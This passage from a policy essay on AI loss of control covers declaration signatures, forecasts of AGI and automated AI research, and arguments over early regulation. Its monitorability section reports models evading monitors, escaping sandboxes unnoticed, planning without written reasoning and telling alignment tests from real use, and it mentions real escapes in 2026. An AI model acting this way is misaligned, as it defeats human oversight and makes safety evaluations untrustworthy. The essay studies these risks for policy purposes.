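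Some measures need hardly any verification because each side wants to carry them out anyway. Every government has reason to make sure its own companies can switch off their models. A country that warns a rival about an escaped model also protects itself, since the rival might otherwise retaliate for an attack the country did not order. These measures seem the most realistic subjects for the American and Chinese talks, though they would not slow AI development.

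### What the signatures show about priority

| Meeting | Passage on catastrophic harm or loss of control | United States | Japan | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | Yes, on both | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Seoul, May 2024 (ministers)** | Yes, on evading human oversight | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| **Paris, February 2025** | No | Refused | Signed | Signed |
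| **New Delhi, February 2026** | No | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Paris Call, November 2026** | Yes, on loss of control | Did not sign | On the Dutch government's list, but not the first one | Did not sign |

Japan signed some declarations that named the danger of losing control of AI and others that did not, so its signatures are better evidence of its support for cooperation than of how much it fears that danger. American decisions on what to sign have changed more with the president than with the evidence. The United States signed two documents on loss of control when the danger was more hypothetical, but did not sign one in November 2026, by which time AI models had escaped from tests.

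A government's signatures also don't reliably predict what it does at home. The United States rejected the Paris Call, yet CAISI tests frontier models before release, and in June officials kept two Anthropic models off the market. In April the Japanese government admitted that its institute could not adequately evaluate models. If an escaped model threatened both countries, American officials would probably understand it better than Japanese officials, who would be more willing to discuss it with other countries.

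### The five questions

The Paris Call addresses the first question well because it names loss of control and links it to misaligned models. Its weakness is that it leaves binding rules to national governments.

| | Paris Call, November 2026 | Trump's UN speech, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Danger named** | Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | International control of AI; lost growth |
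| **When** | No date, but "urgency" about transparency and incident reports | No date |
| **Who is responsible** | Developers, researchers and policymakers in general; national authorities for standards | The Department of Justice, to watch the technology |
| **What is compulsory** | Nothing by itself; national standards where they exist | Nothing new |
| **What yields** | Not settled; developers must be able to stop a model, but no shared limit tells them when | International limits, to growth and the lead over China |

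## Is the danger near or distant? Forecasts, evidence and the arguments over timing

The Paris Call and most of the orders, bills and plans in both countries give no date for loss of control. Forecasts for the abilities that might lead to it range from the end of 2027 to the middle of the century. Evidence from the autumn of 2026 supports the earlier dates, though critics have found weaknesses in it. The date matters less for policy than one might expect, because governments need years to build useful precautions.

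### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and in what year. To count, a system on the market must:

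- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

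The 2050 date therefore applies only if the milestone is reached this century. When the 20% chance that it isn't is included, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance by about 2057 and about a one-in-five chance by 2039. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

The same people have tended to underestimate recent progress. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tracks the length of software tasks that models complete with 80% success, measured in the time they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in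 July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). These errors are only a modest reason to think 2050 is somewhat late, because doing well on software and mathematics is a long way from beating good professionals at every desk job.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and American adults a different question. Its report, *The AI expectations gap*, published that October, found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to work there. AI could also make such a discovery long before it could replace all accountants.

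Other forecasts concern the automation of AI research. A simple model by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, included in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation around 2032. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures to near-full automation at that company by the end of 2027, which he called plausible (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

| Who | When | Milestone | Answer |
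| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Experts** | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| **Superforecasters** | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| **Anthropic staff** | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| **American adults** | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it |
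| **Kwa's model** | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | About 2032 |
| **Todd's extrapolation** | November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |

Most of the apparent disagreement in the table comes from forecasts using different milestones. Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to run most of Anthropic's research in 2028 but not to beat the best professionals in every other office job until much later.

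### Why a date for ability is not a date for catastrophe

None of these milestones is itself a catastrophe. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed group of 40 experts, gives a useful account of what else has to happen. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has a goal that its developers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do cover only the second condition.

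Catastrophe could therefore come long after the forecast date, or never, because researchers might learn to give AI the goals they intend, or operators might restrict what it can reach. Catastrophe could also come earlier. An AI system that is very good at hacking and can copy itself might escape while it still gives poor legal advice and so fails the institute's test for general intelligence. A system that a company used only internally would also fail, because the test requires a product on the market.

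*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a separate survey about harm, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between 19 May and 10 June. For many questions, the institute asked forecasters to assume a particular pace of AI progress, to partly separate the risk that fast progress adds from the risk that exists anyway. It also asked how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. Two days after the survey closed, the US government placed its export controls on Anthropic's models.

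The latest *International AI Safety Report* dates from February 2026, before the summer's escapes from test environments. Bengio and colleagues saw no immediate risk of loss of control then, but they found that AI systems were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release. Experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control "vary widely", according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

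The UN panel published its findings in September, after studying the Hugging Face breach. It concluded that all three conditions had been present together in a real system, and that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. That seems right, because if experts can't agree whether the chance is tiny or large, a government has no good reason to plan only for a tiny one.

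### How much AI research AI now does

The argument for earlier dates depends heavily on AI's growing role in AI research, because a system that helps build its successor could bring later advances sooner. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's role.

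METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check two months later. Its researchers, who had unusual access to the company's internal data, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. They saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

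Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to take much of this on trust. One reason to trust it is that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had not expected one either, and had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

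*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AIs doing research, because the AI agents of 2024 were too weak to do much of it. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. If so, the speedup would happen once and would not cause further speedups.

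*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, supports part of this account. It found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which allows models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. But nostalgebraist's explanation concerns the public data, while METR based its judgement about causes largely on evidence that Anthropic then withheld. Publishing more of that evidence would do more to settle the dispute than another benchmark would.

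### Faster gains in pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability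 a model gave the correct token grew by 2% a year at the earlier rate and 17% a year at the later one.

This looks alarming on a graph, but there are three good reasons for caution. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Catching up this way would make its progress look unusually fast for a short time. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspected a flaw in the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of data.

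The third reason is that loss does not reliably track ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The new acceleration shows the opposite mismatch, with OpenAI's loss breaking from its earlier trend while two capability indices stay on theirs. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how well models use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The data are better evidence that one route to progress has reopened than that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster.

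### Models that are harder to monitor

Sceptics about existential risk often count on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour early. In August 2025 METR found that models from three leading companies struggled to evade monitors. But the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, by December 2026, several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

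Monitors often read a model's written reasoning. The institute therefore tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can solve harder problems without writing steps can also do more planning that monitors cannot see, although the test does not show that it does.

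In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

That figure leaves out the runs in which Mythos refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs:

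(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

Refusals are reassuring only if the model would also refuse when it had its own reasons to escape. More encouragingly, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

METR's Uzay Girit and colleagues compared 19 alignment tests with 36 ability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the temptation was too obvious. Good behaviour in an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is aligned than it used to be.

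This evidence suggests that AI abilities are growing faster than the means of checking them, so a forecast of abilities alone may make the future look safer than it is. The evidence does not establish when the danger might arrive.

### Act now because the danger is close

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on its Anthropic assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that time is short. Cotra starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If each normally contributes half, and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

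Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, tripling the output requires nine times as much work (3² = 9). Cotra uses a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold boost. If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

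Mowshowitz also thinks time is running out, and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. That is a good first step even for sceptics, because reading the report would not slow AI development.

The estimate is sensitive to its starting point. If the speed-up is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, then by the same arithmetic methods would need to improve only 1.6 times as fast and researchers would need to do about 2.6 times as much work. That would be impressive, but not obviously the start of an intelligence explosion.

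Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Research might run short of computing power for experiments, or the best new methods might appear only in larger training runs. These doubts make a one-year forecast look too confident, but they give governments little reason to relax, because even in the slower scenario AI would automate AI research sooner than Davidson had expected.

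### Act now because preparation is slow

A government can also justify early action without believing that the danger is close. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would think it too soon to start work.

The comparison overstates the value of early work on AI, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while nobody knows what a dangerous AI system would look like. An official who had designed safety tests in 2006 would have had to discard most of them. But trained staff, legal access to companies' models and a habit of reporting incidents are useful whatever the system's design, and they take a long time to put in place. Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule, and Japan AISI still had only about 30 people two years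 after it opened.

Suppose a testing regime takes four years to build. Officials put the chance of dangerous AI within four years at 10%, although their median date is more than twenty years away. These two beliefs may sound contradictory, but a constant risk of about 2.6% a year produces both. The chance that dangerous AI arrives within *t* years is then:

1 − 0.9<sup>*t*/4</sup>

This reaches 10% after four years and 50% after about 26. The chance that the tests come too late depends on when the work starts:

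| Work starts | Tests ready | Chance that dangerous AI comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | Year 4 | 10% |
| In 4 years | Year 8 | 19% |
| In 10 years | Year 14 | 31% |
| In 22 years | Year 26, the median date | 50% |

A government that aims to be ready by the median date accepts a one in two chance of being late. The risk over the next four years is 10% in the table, but the tests would not be ready in time to help with it. That period requires quicker measures, such as voluntary access to models and a working off switch. The reason to start building the tests now is the risk in the years after that.

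Whether an early start is worth the money needs a few more assumptions. Suppose that dangerous AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster that killed a million people, and that testing would halve that chance. Starting now instead of in four years lowers the chance of being caught without tests by 9 percentage points, so it saves on average:

0.09 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 4,500 lives

If the four extra years cost $500 million each, that is about $440,000 per life. US agencies usually value a life saved at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules.

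The 10% figure matters less than it appears to. If the chance within four years were only 1%, the median date would be about 276 years away, but the cost would still be only about $4 million per life. The project is a poor use of money if the tests don't work on the systems that eventually arrive. Officials should worry more about that than about whether the median is 2040 or 2060.

The result depends on the assumption that officials will not get four years' clear warning. If they could count on that much warning, they could wait for it before starting and still finish in time, whatever the yearly risk. Recent experience suggests that they can't count on it. METR's own team had not expected Anthropic's speed-up, and the survey panel's forecast for the end of 2026 was nearly out of date within three weeks.

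### Attend first to present harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers rejected the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that the harms of AI are real and present, that they come from the companies and people who use it, and that visions of an apocalypse distract from those harms. The Obama White House had also put present problems first, though partly because it thought general AI was decades away.

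The best argument for addressing present harms before the risks of superintelligence is that governments can check whether their remedies work. When a hiring program rejects qualified applicants, investigators can find the victims, trace the fault and check whether a new rule fixes it. Nobody can check a rule meant to prevent harm from superintelligence in the same way, so a government may spend years on precautions that do nothing. People harmed today also have a stronger claim to help than people who, according to a forecast, may be in danger.

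Present harms and catastrophic risks are less separate than either side suggests. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts to rate AI risks on one scale, from negligible to catastrophic, in areas that included privacy, unequal treatment and physical harm. The experts considered the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment as well as from dangerous capabilities. Present harms can grow into catastrophes, and by the summer of 2026 these harms included AI systems acting against their operators' intentions.

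The reply to Gebru and Bender is mostly an objection to putting present harms first. Officials can fix a biased hiring program after it has done harm, but they would have no chance to correct an AI system after an existential catastrophe. Work on present harms and work on existential risk also rarely compete for much money. Japan's AI safety institute, for instance, gets such a small share of the AI budget that the government could pay for both by spending slightly less on promoting AI.

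### Treat delay as the greater danger

Trump's version of this view is that delay would let China win. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued more broadly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that these preventable deaths were "a form of murder". About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 30 million deaths, far more than any safety test is likely to prevent in an ordinary year.

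This argument is serious, and the same arithmetic is the best answer to it. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so 30 million is roughly 0.4% of the population. A one-year delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations. A 30-day review would need to lower it by only about 0.03 points. Anyone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that a careful review removes even a small part of it, should accept the review.

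A better objection from Andreessen's side is that delay may not improve safety. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses Pachocki's proposal that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. When the limit rose, progress might jump to where it would have been without the limit.

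Andreessen's criticism would be fair if a pause did nothing but cause delay. Pachocki's proposal partly avoids that criticism because the pause would end when monitoring improves rather than on a fixed date, so a company that wants to move faster has to get better at monitoring its models. Whether that works depends on who decides that the monitoring is good enough. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would make its own commitment.
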